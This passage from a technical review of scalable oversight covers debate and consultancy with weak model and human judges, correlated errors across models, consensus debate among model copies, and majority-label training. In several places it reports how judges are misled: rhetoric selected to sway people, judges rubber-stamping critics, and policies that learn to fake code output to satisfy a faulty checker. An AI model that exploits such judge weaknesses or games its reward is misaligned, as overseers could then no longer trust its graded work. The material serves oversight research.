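| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% |

The main measure is *macro-F1*. For one class of answers,

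F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the members of the class that the judge identified, FP the answers it wrongly put in the class, and FN the members it missed. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 for correct answers and F1 for incorrect ones. A judge that accepted everything Opus 4.6 wrote would be right about 61% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.76 for correct answers but 0 for incorrect ones, which gives a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

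Adding a critic to open consultancy raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points for both the larger Qwen pair and Gemini, and by 15.7 for Opus. It made no detectable difference for gpt-oss (+1.4) or the smaller Qwen pair (−0.2).

A June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added competition mathematics. Debate beat consultancy there for the larger Qwen pair and for gpt-oss, but not clearly for the smaller Qwen pair. A commenter objected that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are evenly split, since a judge guessing at random scores higher by accepting half the answers than by accepting 90% of them. In reply, the researchers calculated that ordinary accuracy had also risen, by 7.6 to 10.9 points for the three pairs that debate helped on code and logic. J rose by 0.26 to 0.29. The improvement therefore does not depend on the use of macro-F1.

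### What a one-sided defence adds

The researchers also showed judges the bare solution, without any defence. For the Opus pair, the published error counts imply the following:

| What the judge read | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 65% | 41% | 0.25 |
| Solution and the proposer's defence | 96% | 70% | 0.26 |
| Solution, defence and critic | 99% | 47% | 0.52 |

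The defence raised the judge's acceptance rate by about 30 points for both right and wrong answers, so the judge got no better at telling them apart. Gemini's judge moved in the same direction. On code, the defence had little net effect. With the larger Qwen pair, it turned 58 rejections into acceptances and 57 acceptances into rejections.

The critic undid much of this damage. Wrong answers that the judge accepted fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all answers for the larger Qwen pair, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus. Elasky and colleagues report these drops as 7.3 to 10.0 points. As a share of wrong answers only, they are larger, roughly 23 to 28 points. Wrongful rejections changed by less than 3 points.

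Part of debate's apparent benefit comes from comparing it with consultancy, where the judge hears only a defence of the answer. Compared with showing the judge the solution alone, adding the Opus critic's opening statement raised acceptance of right answers by 33 points and of wrong answers by 8.5. In mathematics, the gpt-oss judge had a macro-F1 of 0.750 with the solution alone, 0.682 after a one-sided defence and 0.746 after a debate, so adding the critic only recovered almost all of what the defence had lost. A developer who can withhold the proposer's defence should also compare debate with showing the judge only the solution, which takes less compute.

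### Why the two errors teach different things

In an invented example, a judge sees 100 answers, 60 of them right. It rewards 90% of the right answers (54) and 30% of the wrong ones (12), so 18% of the rewarded answers are wrong. J, the difference between those two rates, is 0.6. If a critic gets the judge to reward only 20% of the wrong answers (8), J rises to 0.7 and the wrong share of rewarded answers falls to 13%. J would also rise to 0.7 if the judge rewarded all 60 right answers and the same 12 wrong ones, but 17% of the rewarded answers would still be wrong.

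If the judge's errors were random, the two improvements should help training about equally, because they raise J by the same amount. Experiments mostly support this. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training runs with randomly corrupted rewards, in which swapping the two error rates did not show either kind of error to be generally worse. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), points to a modest difference in the experiment by Rad and colleagues. At J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

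The difference becomes much larger when the errors follow a pattern. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on sums with decimals and built faults into the checker. When it rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the models stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. When it accepted any response containing the word "python", they learned to write code and make up its output. One model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker. With a third fault, the checker accepted wrong answers that were near the right one, which is closer to what a lenient judge might do. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer, so nearly all responses earned the same reward and learning stalled.

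When a judge wrongly accepts a kind of response, training makes that kind more common, so the error matters more over time. Responses the judge wrongly rejects become rarer, so that error matters less, provided the policy has another way to give the right answer. That condition failed in the experiment by Yue and Vance because the former capitals had no other correct name.

Model judges are usually more likely to accept a wrong answer, which is the more dangerous error, than to reject a right one. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones, but also a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. Judges can also miss more wrong answers as the policy improves. One judge, working without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger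 model's.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to improve a judge's verdicts. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge must also check the critique, for instance by running the critic's counterexample through the program, rather than take it on trust and summarise it.

To test the second condition, they had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' explanations and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the code or deriving the rule. The last two columns below give the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done such work. The first three columns give macro-F1 scores, and the critic's score is calculated from the published counts of its verdicts.

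| Debaters | Judge, solution only | Critic | Judge in debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 67% | 53% |

In the top three pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge, and the judge ended up about as good as the critic. In the bottom two, the critic had nothing to add, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. The debater was better at checking solutions than at finding them in all five pairs, so that advantage alone wasn't enough to help the judge.

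A programming problem from the top pair is the best example of the judge's checking. The task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes, or to report that none exists. The judge first accepted a faulty program after tracing the examples in the problem statement. In the debate, the critic argued that the program's lower limit for the sum was too low. The judge worked out that three nodes give a sum of at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, made up a test with a smaller sum, and saw the program fail.

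The gpt-oss judge accepted another program with 99% confidence, even though it printed 4 for an input of 0 when the right answer was 1. The critic had pointed out that input, but the judge replied with a table in which it falsely claimed that the program had a special rule for 0.

The evidence for the critic's advantage is stronger than the evidence for checking. Both conditions held or failed together in all five pairs, so the comparison can't separate them. No person verified the reviewer's labels. In their June update, Elasky and colleagues concluded that even the successful judges were probably "rubber stamping" the critic. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of this drop. But a judge can also write out a long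 derivation and still reach the conclusion the critic argued for.

Replacing the judge supports this reading. When the researchers had the 122B model judge the same code debates, macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81 while macro-F1 after debate stayed at about 0.84, so debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Debate seems to raise a weak judge to roughly the critic's level but no higher. In training, the critic is usually another copy of the policy, so a reward that follows the critic comes close to letting the policy grade itself.

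Telling the judge to check harder does not reliably help. The original instructions for code were to distrust the proposer's defence and look for a concrete input that would break the program. The larger Qwen judge sometimes made up such an input. In one case, it rejected a correct program that both debaters had endorsed, claiming that it overwrote the last item in a list, although the preceding line of code prevented this. Removing these instructions raised the judge's macro-F1 after consultancy by 8 points, which halved debate's advantage over consultancy to 7.3 points. The gpt-oss judge did worse without the instructions, partly because it returned more verdicts in an unreadable format.

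### Borrowed framing and easy agreement

Judges that accepted wrong answers to the logic puzzles had usually tested them against the proposer's rule instead of against the puzzle. The reviewer found this error, which Elasky and colleagues call *frame inheritance*, in at least 89% of these cases. In one consultancy, the proposer claimed that the output consisted of the original grid, two mirror images and another copy of the original. The judge compared rows of the answer, which had 165 wrong cells, with this description and found that they matched. One of the puzzle's examples contradicted the rule, but the judge never tested the rule on it.

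On code, the two weaker judges mostly repeated the debaters' claims as though they had confirmed them. In 35% to 70% of cases where a judge accepted a faulty program, depending on the code pair, it had run only the tests the debaters had already published. Tests chosen by someone who believes the program works are unlikely to reveal its faults.

Agreement between the debaters encourages such shortcuts. The gpt-oss judge usually did its own work when only the proposer had spoken, but seldom did once the critic had also taken a position. In some pairs, the critic's agreement was weak evidence that the answer was right. When the Opus critic objected, the answer was wrong 92% of the time, but when it agreed, the answer was right only 74% of the time, not far above the proposer's overall accuracy of 60.5%. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) documents a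 similar imbalance when a model checks answers without a debate. The model was nearly always right to reject an answer, but a substantial share of the answers it accepted were wrong.

### When the debaters share a mistake

A critic can object usefully only if it notices the error. In the gems problem, a critic that also subtracts 35 from the emeralds will get the same answer as the proposer, 560, and agree. The judge then reads two calculations with the same result and no disputed line to check. Forcing the critic to object doesn't solve this, because the critic still doesn't know which line is wrong and can choose what to object to no better than if the solution were correct.

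In the five pairs, critics endorsed between 22% (Gemini) and 53% (gpt-oss) of the wrong answers they saw. Most of these endorsements, like most of the judges', came from accepting the proposer's framing. The proposer and critic were copies of the same model, and the judge came from the same developer, so all three may have shared blind spots. The researchers think this is likely and say they plan to test judges from other model families.

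Studies suggest that switching to a different model family would help less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

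Some of this agreement occurs because certain questions have one especially tempting wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for that across 38 models and ten sets of questions and still found more shared errors than chance predicts. The excess was about half as large between the models whose writing differed most in structure.

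Judges share errors too. If k judges have error rates with an average correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. Hossain and colleagues measured r = 0.56 for three leading models from different companies, which makes three judges worth about 1.4. These judges were 91–93% accurate, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have matched it almost always.

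A judge that shares the proposer's mistake will reward it. Kim and colleagues saw this when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The judge overrated weaker models because it accepted the errors they shared with it, and underrated stronger ones because it could not recognise right answers to questions it had got wrong. Scalable oversight has to work in the second situation, where the judge is weaker than the policy.

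A critic might do better than these figures suggest, for two reasons. First, checking a solution is a different task from producing one, and the debaters in the five pairs classified 76–91% of solutions correctly although they could solve only 60–74% of the problems. Second, a weaker judge may fail on different questions. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones. But the small models make many errors, so a judge that fails on different questions may also fail on more of them.

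### People can be led as well

Human judges don't share a model's training, but style can influence them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), using four short detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, using the same evidence. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, by adding jargon, padding or logical fallacies, or by repeating early information to anchor the reader's opinion. Each of 369 participants read one debate and said who they thought was guilty.

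The rewriting moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). It helped that side whether it was right or wrong. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so it is unclear from this study which of them works.

These debates were also selected for persuasiveness. The researchers tried each one on six model judges and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of selected rhetoric, and unselected rhetoric might have a smaller effect. But training also selects for whatever sways the judge, and does so far more intensively, so the selection makes the study more relevant to debate as a training signal. The experiment does not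 show that trained debaters would discover these techniques on their own.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, because the order never changed within a story. The comparison is therefore between two pairs of stories, and the culprit may have been easier to identify in one pair. On average, participants did little better than guessing, so they had little firm knowledge for rhetoric to overcome. Those who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than everyone else did (48% against 63%), but people who already disbelieved a side may also have been quicker to call it biased.

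*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), an AAAI study of human oversight, found that people can convince themselves of a wrong answer even without a persuasive opponent. In the study, 106 freelancers assessed GPT-4's answers to 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. For each question, they stated their confidence, read the model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Their research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, although the overall shift towards the answer was smaller in those cases.

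The participants' explanations resemble frame inheritance. Many looked up individual claims in the model's answer and treated them as confirmed if they found no contradiction. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Half the participants also received a list of research questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. When its answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of these questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Accepting every answer would have scored 75%.

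The main experiment had no debate, so an opponent who pointed out the specific error might have helped. In a preliminary study with 192 other participants and an older model, people who could chat with the model were right 69% of the time. Those who also read a short argument for each option were right 73% of the time, and the model alone was right 75% of the time.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On the factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered what they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Easier questions would also produce shorter conversations, so the difference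 doesn't prove this. But the strategy would explain the higher scores even if participants had no skill at spotting the model's errors, and training on such judgments would reward every answer that the person couldn't already judge.

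## What discussion among copies of a model does to their answers

The result of a consensus debate depends on copies of a model that share the same training and read one another's mistakes, with no judge for a debater to mislead. Discussion might help the copies find the right answer, or it might only make them agree.

### Discussion compared with a simple vote

In the consensus debates that Du and colleagues introduced, all the copies revise their answers at the same time, so each sees the others' revisions only in the next round. With three copies and two rounds, debate got 81.8% of arithmetic problems right, compared with 67.0% for a single copy and 69.0% for a majority vote without discussion. On 100 grade-school mathematics problems, debate scored 85% and voting 81%, a difference that could be due to chance. In some debates, all the copies started with wrong answers and ended with the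 right one, which a vote on the original answers can't achieve. But the copies were "agreeable", and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. When the copies settled on a wrong answer, they confidently affirmed it.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, attribute most of the benefit to voting. They tested five copies of a model on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72.1%, a two-round debate 73.8%, and a vote on the copies' first answers 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.3% and 72.4%.

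The conflict with the earlier results may come partly from how a program extracts the final answer from a response. When Choi and colleagues used the 2023 extraction method on grade-school mathematics, debate scored 75.3% and voting scored 67.0%. When they told the copies to state their answers in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate scored 88.7%. The older method sometimes missed correct answers and marked them wrong, so discussion may have seemed to improve the reasoning when it only made the answers easier to extract.

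The seven-set average also exaggerates voting's lead. With Qwen, most of the gap comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two-round debate scored 76%. On the five sets without calculation, debate matched voting or beat it by up to 2.7 percentage points. With 126 to 300 questions per set, those differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

### Why beliefs might not improve on average

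To explain their results, Choi and colleagues model each copy as having a weight for every possible answer. A copy's belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, and the copy gives the answer with that probability. After each round, the copy adds 1 to an answer's weight for every copy that gave that answer, including itself.

Suppose three copies are choosing between 595 and 560 in the gems problem. Each starts with a weight of 3 on the correct answer, 595, and 2 on 560, so its belief in 595 is 3/5, or 60%. One round can go four ways:

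| Copies that answer 595 | Probability | Each copy's new belief in 595 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |

Weighted by their probabilities, the new beliefs average exactly 60%, because on average 1.8 of the three new units of weight go to 595, the same 60% share it already had. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a *martingale*. Individual debates can move towards the truth or away from it, but under these rules these movements cancel out on average.

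Voting does help, because it amplifies whichever answer is most probable. In this example, a vote on the first answers is right 64.8% of the time, but a vote after one round of discussion is right only 64.2% of the time, because all three copies have updated on the same evidence and are more likely to err together. Discussion raises the chance that all three agree from 28% to 31% without making the vote more accurate. If each copy's belief in 595 were 40%, voting would amplify a wrong answer, and the first vote would be right only 35% of the time.

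The theorem requires each copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies it reads. This holds when all the copies start with the same beliefs and see every answer, but it can fail when they see only some of the answers. The update rule also assumes that copies count answers without assessing the reasoning behind them, so a correct derivation and a bad guess each add 1 to the count for their answer.

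Choi and colleagues report that the average accuracy of individual copies stays roughly flat from one debate round to the next, which fairly describes most of their multiple-choice results. But on grade-school mathematics, copies of Qwen were right 87.1% of the time when they answered separately, 77.4% in the first debate round and 72.9% in the fifth. The martingale model doesn't predict such a fall, so discussion must have done some harm that the model leaves out. The limit of 512 tokens per response may have contributed to the fall by cutting off some solutions.

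The researchers also tested what would happen if discussion favoured correct answers. When they froze each copy's answer as soon as it was correct, which requires an answer key, Qwen's average after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. They also tried a rule that needs no key, under which a copy keeps any answer that matches the majority. That reached 75%, still below the 77% from a vote without discussion.

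### When the reasoning carries information

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, prove that debate can beat a vote on the first answers. In their model, copies infer how to interpret a question, and each response is evidence for or against an interpretation:

belief in an interpretation ∝ prior belief × fit with the question × fit with response 1 × … × fit with response n

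The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". "Fit" is the probability of seeing that question or response if the interpretation were correct.

If two copies subtract the 35 twice in the gems problem and a third correctly subtracts it once, a vote chooses 560 instead of 595. To weigh the solutions by probability instead, this example assumes that the question and the prior beliefs favour neither reading, and that each wrong solution is three times as probable under the wrong reading as under the right one. If the third solution is 20 times as probable under the right reading, the odds are 20 to 9 in favour of 595. If it is only four times as probable, the odds are 4 to 9 and 560 wins. Unlike in the counting model, a better argument can outweigh a worse one made by more copies.

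The theorem assumes that the correct interpretation fits the question best and makes a correct answer most likely. It also assumes that at least one initial response clearly supports this interpretation, and that the copies' responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed. The last assumption is doubtful because copies of one model tend to share errors, yet the formula counts each response as independent evidence. If each response favours the wrong interpretation by only 1.5 to 1, the formula multiplies the odds from ten responses to about 58 to 1.

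In *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), Estornell and Liu used this kind of model to show that debates often converge on the majority opinion even when it is a common misconception. Du and colleagues had similarly observed that when many copies independently gave the same fact, it was very hard to persuade one of them to change its answer. This resistance protects shared false beliefs just as much as well-known truths.

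In experiments by Hu and colleagues, seven copies of a model assessed answers and debated for up to ten rounds. Debate beat a vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and task, lost in six and tied in one. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on all six tasks, rising from 77.8% to 81.8% on one. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% on another. Most differences were small compared with their margins of error.

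Discussion also made the copies' verdicts more uniform. On one task, the number of correct copies varied widely at first, but after two rounds usually either all seven were right or all seven were wrong. A 4–3 split is a sign that a question is difficult, but after discussion the copies can be unanimous even on difficult questions. A developer who uses the final majority as a training label can therefore miss that difficulty.

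### The assumption that decides between the theories

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, combine the two possibilities in one model. They keep the counting rule but let each copy add a second kind of evidence, its *private critique* of the solutions it has read. The expected change in its belief in the right answer is

change = δ / (old total weight + weight added this round)

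Here δ is the expected weight the critique gives to the right answer, minus the weight it would give that answer if it merely repeated the copy's current belief.

Suppose each copy in the earlier example also adds 2 units of weight based on its own critique. Its total weight rises from 5 to 10. If 60% of the critique's weight goes to 595, δ is zero and the expected belief stays at 60%, as in the martingale. If 80% goes to 595, δ is 0.4 and the expected belief rises to 64%. If only 40% goes to 595, the expected belief falls to 56%.

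The effect of discussion therefore depends on whether a copy that reads conflicting solutions can identify the right one more reliably than it could from its current belief alone. Choi and colleagues leave this ability out of their model, while Hu and colleagues assume that the responses contain the necessary information and that copies use it correctly. Neither proof can establish whether a particular model has this ability on a particular kind of question.

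Even a positive δ has diminishing returns. Each round adds to the total weight, so the same critique moves beliefs less each time. The copies also read increasingly similar material and their errors become more correlated, which makes the final vote less useful. According to Liu and colleagues, this explains why accuracy often peaks after a few rounds and then declines.

*Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning* also trains the critique directly. The policy first writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem. The program selects one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, and shows both to the policy in random order. The policy then writes new solutions. Every solution, old or new, earns a reward of +1 if it matches the answer key and −1 if it doesn't. Because the most common answer is sometimes wrong, the policy can't earn the full reward by always following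 it.

The researchers compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning from the same answer key. They then gave four sets of competition problems to five copies of each trained model, with one round of discussion:

| Model | Training | Vote before discussion | Vote after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-debate | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 52.8% | 52.9% |
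| Qwen3-4B | Self-debate | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-debate | 56.7% | 61.6% |

After ordinary training, discussion barely improved the vote's accuracy, as the martingale predicts. After self-debate training, it added 1.7 to 4.9 points. Self-debate training also produces extra solutions for each problem, so part of the higher starting accuracy may come from more practice, but extra practice alone is less likely to explain the larger gain from discussion. The results suggest that models can learn to use their peers' reasoning, but the training depended on an answer key, which consensus labels are supposed to replace. The results don't show whether the skill carries over to tasks without a key, and all four test sets were in mathematics.

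### Agreement at the expense of accuracy

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) separates the effect of reading other copies' answers from the effect of answering again. Teams of ten copies answered difficult mathematics problems (GSM-Hard) and science, logic and accounting questions (MMLU-Hard), then revised their answers twice. In the debate condition, each copy saw shortened solutions from the other nine, with the most confident first. In the self-correction condition, each copy saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, each copy saw other copies' solutions to unrelated problems.

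| Model | Questions | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM-Hard | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B | GSM-Hard | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM-Hard | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Hard | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | MMLU-Hard | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Hard | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

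Self-correction beat debate in all six rows, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens, mostly because every copy had to read many solutions. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, even solutions to other problems helped more than solutions to the problem being solved.

The copies' answers became more alike as they discussed. On MMLU-Hard, an average of 90.1% of Qwen's copies gave their team's most common answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after self-correction, yet the debating teams were six points less accurate. The copies adopted the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time, and 77.2% of the time even when each copy could see only two others. These figures include cases in which that answer was right, so they don't measure error by themselves.

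To find out whether changing answers helps, Bertalanič and Fortuna counted how often copies abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen's copies abandoned 12.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones. The researchers call this pattern constructive, but its effect on accuracy depends on how many answers were right at the start. At these rates, gains and losses cancel out if about 59% were right, and discussion would lower the average accuracy of any team that started above that.

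Conformity doesn't explain every failure. On GSM-Hard, Ministral's copies abandoned 70% of their right answers, but they agreed less after debate (42.3%) than after self-correction (55.2%). Long prompts seem to have disrupted their reasoning. The limit of 350 tokens per response may have made this worse, since the same model often failed to produce a readable answer within that limit in pilot runs on MMLU-Hard.

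These were small models with no assigned roles and no training for discussion, so the results may not apply to stronger models. But Bertalanič and Fortuna cite an experiment by Wynn and colleagues in which accuracy fell during debate even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Models gave up correct answers under pressure from the other models. Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern in uniform panels of judges.

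### Agreement as the result of examining evidence

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, make the strongest case for seeking agreement. They argue that a weak judge can't reliably choose between two sophisticated arguments, so the stronger models should settle as much of the dispute as they can themselves. Their procedure, *Disagreement Resolution*, starts with two models that have given different answers:

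1. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies the *crux*, which is the premise, step or sub-question that causes the disagreement.
2. It examines the evidence on that point, states its confidence, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other model's.
3. The exchange ends when the models agree, or after five turns.
4. A weaker model reads the transcript and gives the final answer.

In the gems problem, the crux would be whether the 35 applies to the emeralds as well as the rubies. A model that finds nothing in the question to support applying it to the emeralds has a reason to abandon 560, whichever answer is more popular. If the models still disagree, the judge at least knows which point to check.

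The researchers tested two pairs of models on 620 graduate-level multiple-choice questions. They kept only questions on which exactly one model of the pair was initially right. Averaged over all conditions, the accuracy was:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Standard debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |
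| Always trusting the stronger model of the pair | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat standard debate in ten of twelve conditions. But standard debate did no better than picking one of the two models' answers at random, and always trusting the stronger model would have beaten both methods. With stronger judges, standard debate came out slightly ahead. The judge contributed almost nothing to Disagreement Resolution, accepting the models' answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed. The 62.1% therefore measures how often the models persuaded each other of the right answer, rather than how well a weak judge can supervise them.

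A model that weighs evidence should change its answer more often when it is wrong than when it is right. A model that merely conforms will change just as often in both cases. The counts that Jiang and colleagues publish make it possible to check this:

| Pair | Model | Switched when right | Switched when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| A | Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| B | GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
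| B | Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o gave way almost every time, whether or not it was right. Kimi was much more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, which is what a positive δ means. Pair B averaged 67.6%, above the 64.9% of its stronger member, while pair A averaged 56.5%, below the 64.4% Claude scored alone. Thus, given the same instructions to look for a crux, pair B did weigh the evidence to some extent, while pair A mostly conformed.

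The models' stated confidence doesn't show which of the two has occurred. Jiang and colleagues converted "high" confidence to a probability of 75% and calculated Brier scores. A model that always claimed high confidence would score about 0.06 on right answers and 0.56 on wrong ones. GLM scored 0.07 to 0.08 and 0.54 to 0.55, so it must have claimed high confidence nearly every time. Jiang and colleagues conclude that well-calibrated models reach the truth more often, but a model that always claims high confidence would produce the same pattern, because its score is low whenever its answer is right.

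Jiang and colleagues call a shared wrong conclusion an *agreement trap*. They assume the models follow their instructions honestly, and they did not train any model with the procedure. They also paired different models and excluded questions on which both started out wrong. Copies of one model are more likely to start with the same mistake, and then there is no crux to find.

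## Making preference labels from the majority answer

Discussion leaves the copies divided into a majority and a minority, whether or not it improves their answers, and a developer can train on that division without an answer key. Samanta and colleagues at Meta call their version of this method *Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment* (MACA).

### From a debate to training pairs

For each question, MACA works as follows:

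1. M copies of the model each write a solution.
2. In each of the remaining R − 1 rounds, every copy reads the others' latest solutions and writes a new one.
3. A program extracts the M final answers and takes the most common one as the majority label, breaking ties at random.
4. The program puts the final solutions that reached this answer into a supporting set, G⁺, and all the others into a dissenting set, G⁻.
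5. Training makes solutions like those in G⁺ more probable, and most versions also make solutions like those in G⁻ less probable.

The trained copies can then debate new questions, and the cycle can start again.

Samanta and colleagues tried four training objectives. For GRPO, the policy writes new solutions after the debate, and each earns the reward

r(y) = 1[A(y) = â]

Here y is the new solution, A(y) is its final answer and â is the majority label. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The advantage is this reward minus the group mean, without the division by the standard deviation.

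DPO uses the solutions from the debate itself. It pairs every supporting solution y⁺ with every dissenting solution y⁻ and minimises the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(y⁺|x) / p_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(p(y⁻|x) / p_ref(y⁻|x)) ] )

The prompt x consists of the question and the solutions a copy read before giving its final answer. The other symbols mean the same as in the earlier DPO formula, and the researchers set β to 0.1.

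KTO, a relative of DPO, does not need pairs. It treats each solution separately, raising the probability of supporting solutions and lowering that of dissenting ones relative to the reference model. Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest objective, trains the model to imitate only the supporting solutions.

### Three answers and two possible truths

Suppose three copies finish on 12, 12 and 15. The program puts solutions 1 and 2 in G⁺ and solution 3 in G⁻:

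| | If the truth is 12 | If the truth is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 12 | 12 |
| First DPO pair | Solution 1 preferred to solution 3 | Solution 1 preferred to solution 3 |
| Second DPO pair | Solution 2 preferred to solution 3 | Solution 2 preferred to solution 3 |
| Effect of training | Correct answer more likely | Wrong answer more likely |

The algorithm does not take the correct answer as an input, so the training data are the same whichever answer is right. DPO therefore lowers the loss by the same amount in either case, and GRPO has the same limitation, as in the gems example.

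If all three copies answer 12, DPO has no pair to learn from, but GRPO can still use the label because some of the new solutions may differ. If the copies answer 12, 15 and 9, the random tie-break picks one solution as the winner over the other two. Such three-way splits were common with the smallest model in the experiments, whose copies gave no two matching answers on 45.6% of grade-school problems before training. The published algorithm has no step that drops these questions.

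Samanta and colleagues reproduce a debate that went wrong in the way the right-hand column describes. Two travellers have a flight at 8 pm, must check in two hours early and need an hour to reach the terminal, so they have to leave home by 5 pm. The copies first answered 7 pm, 9 pm and 5 pm. After reading the others' solutions, the first copy switched to 9 pm and the second kept its answer. The third also kept its answer of 5 pm, and explained that the others were adding the travel time instead of working backwards. The majority label is 9 pm, so DPO would use this correct explanation as the rejected example in both pairs. A vote before the discussion would have been a three-way tie, so the discussion created the wrong majority.

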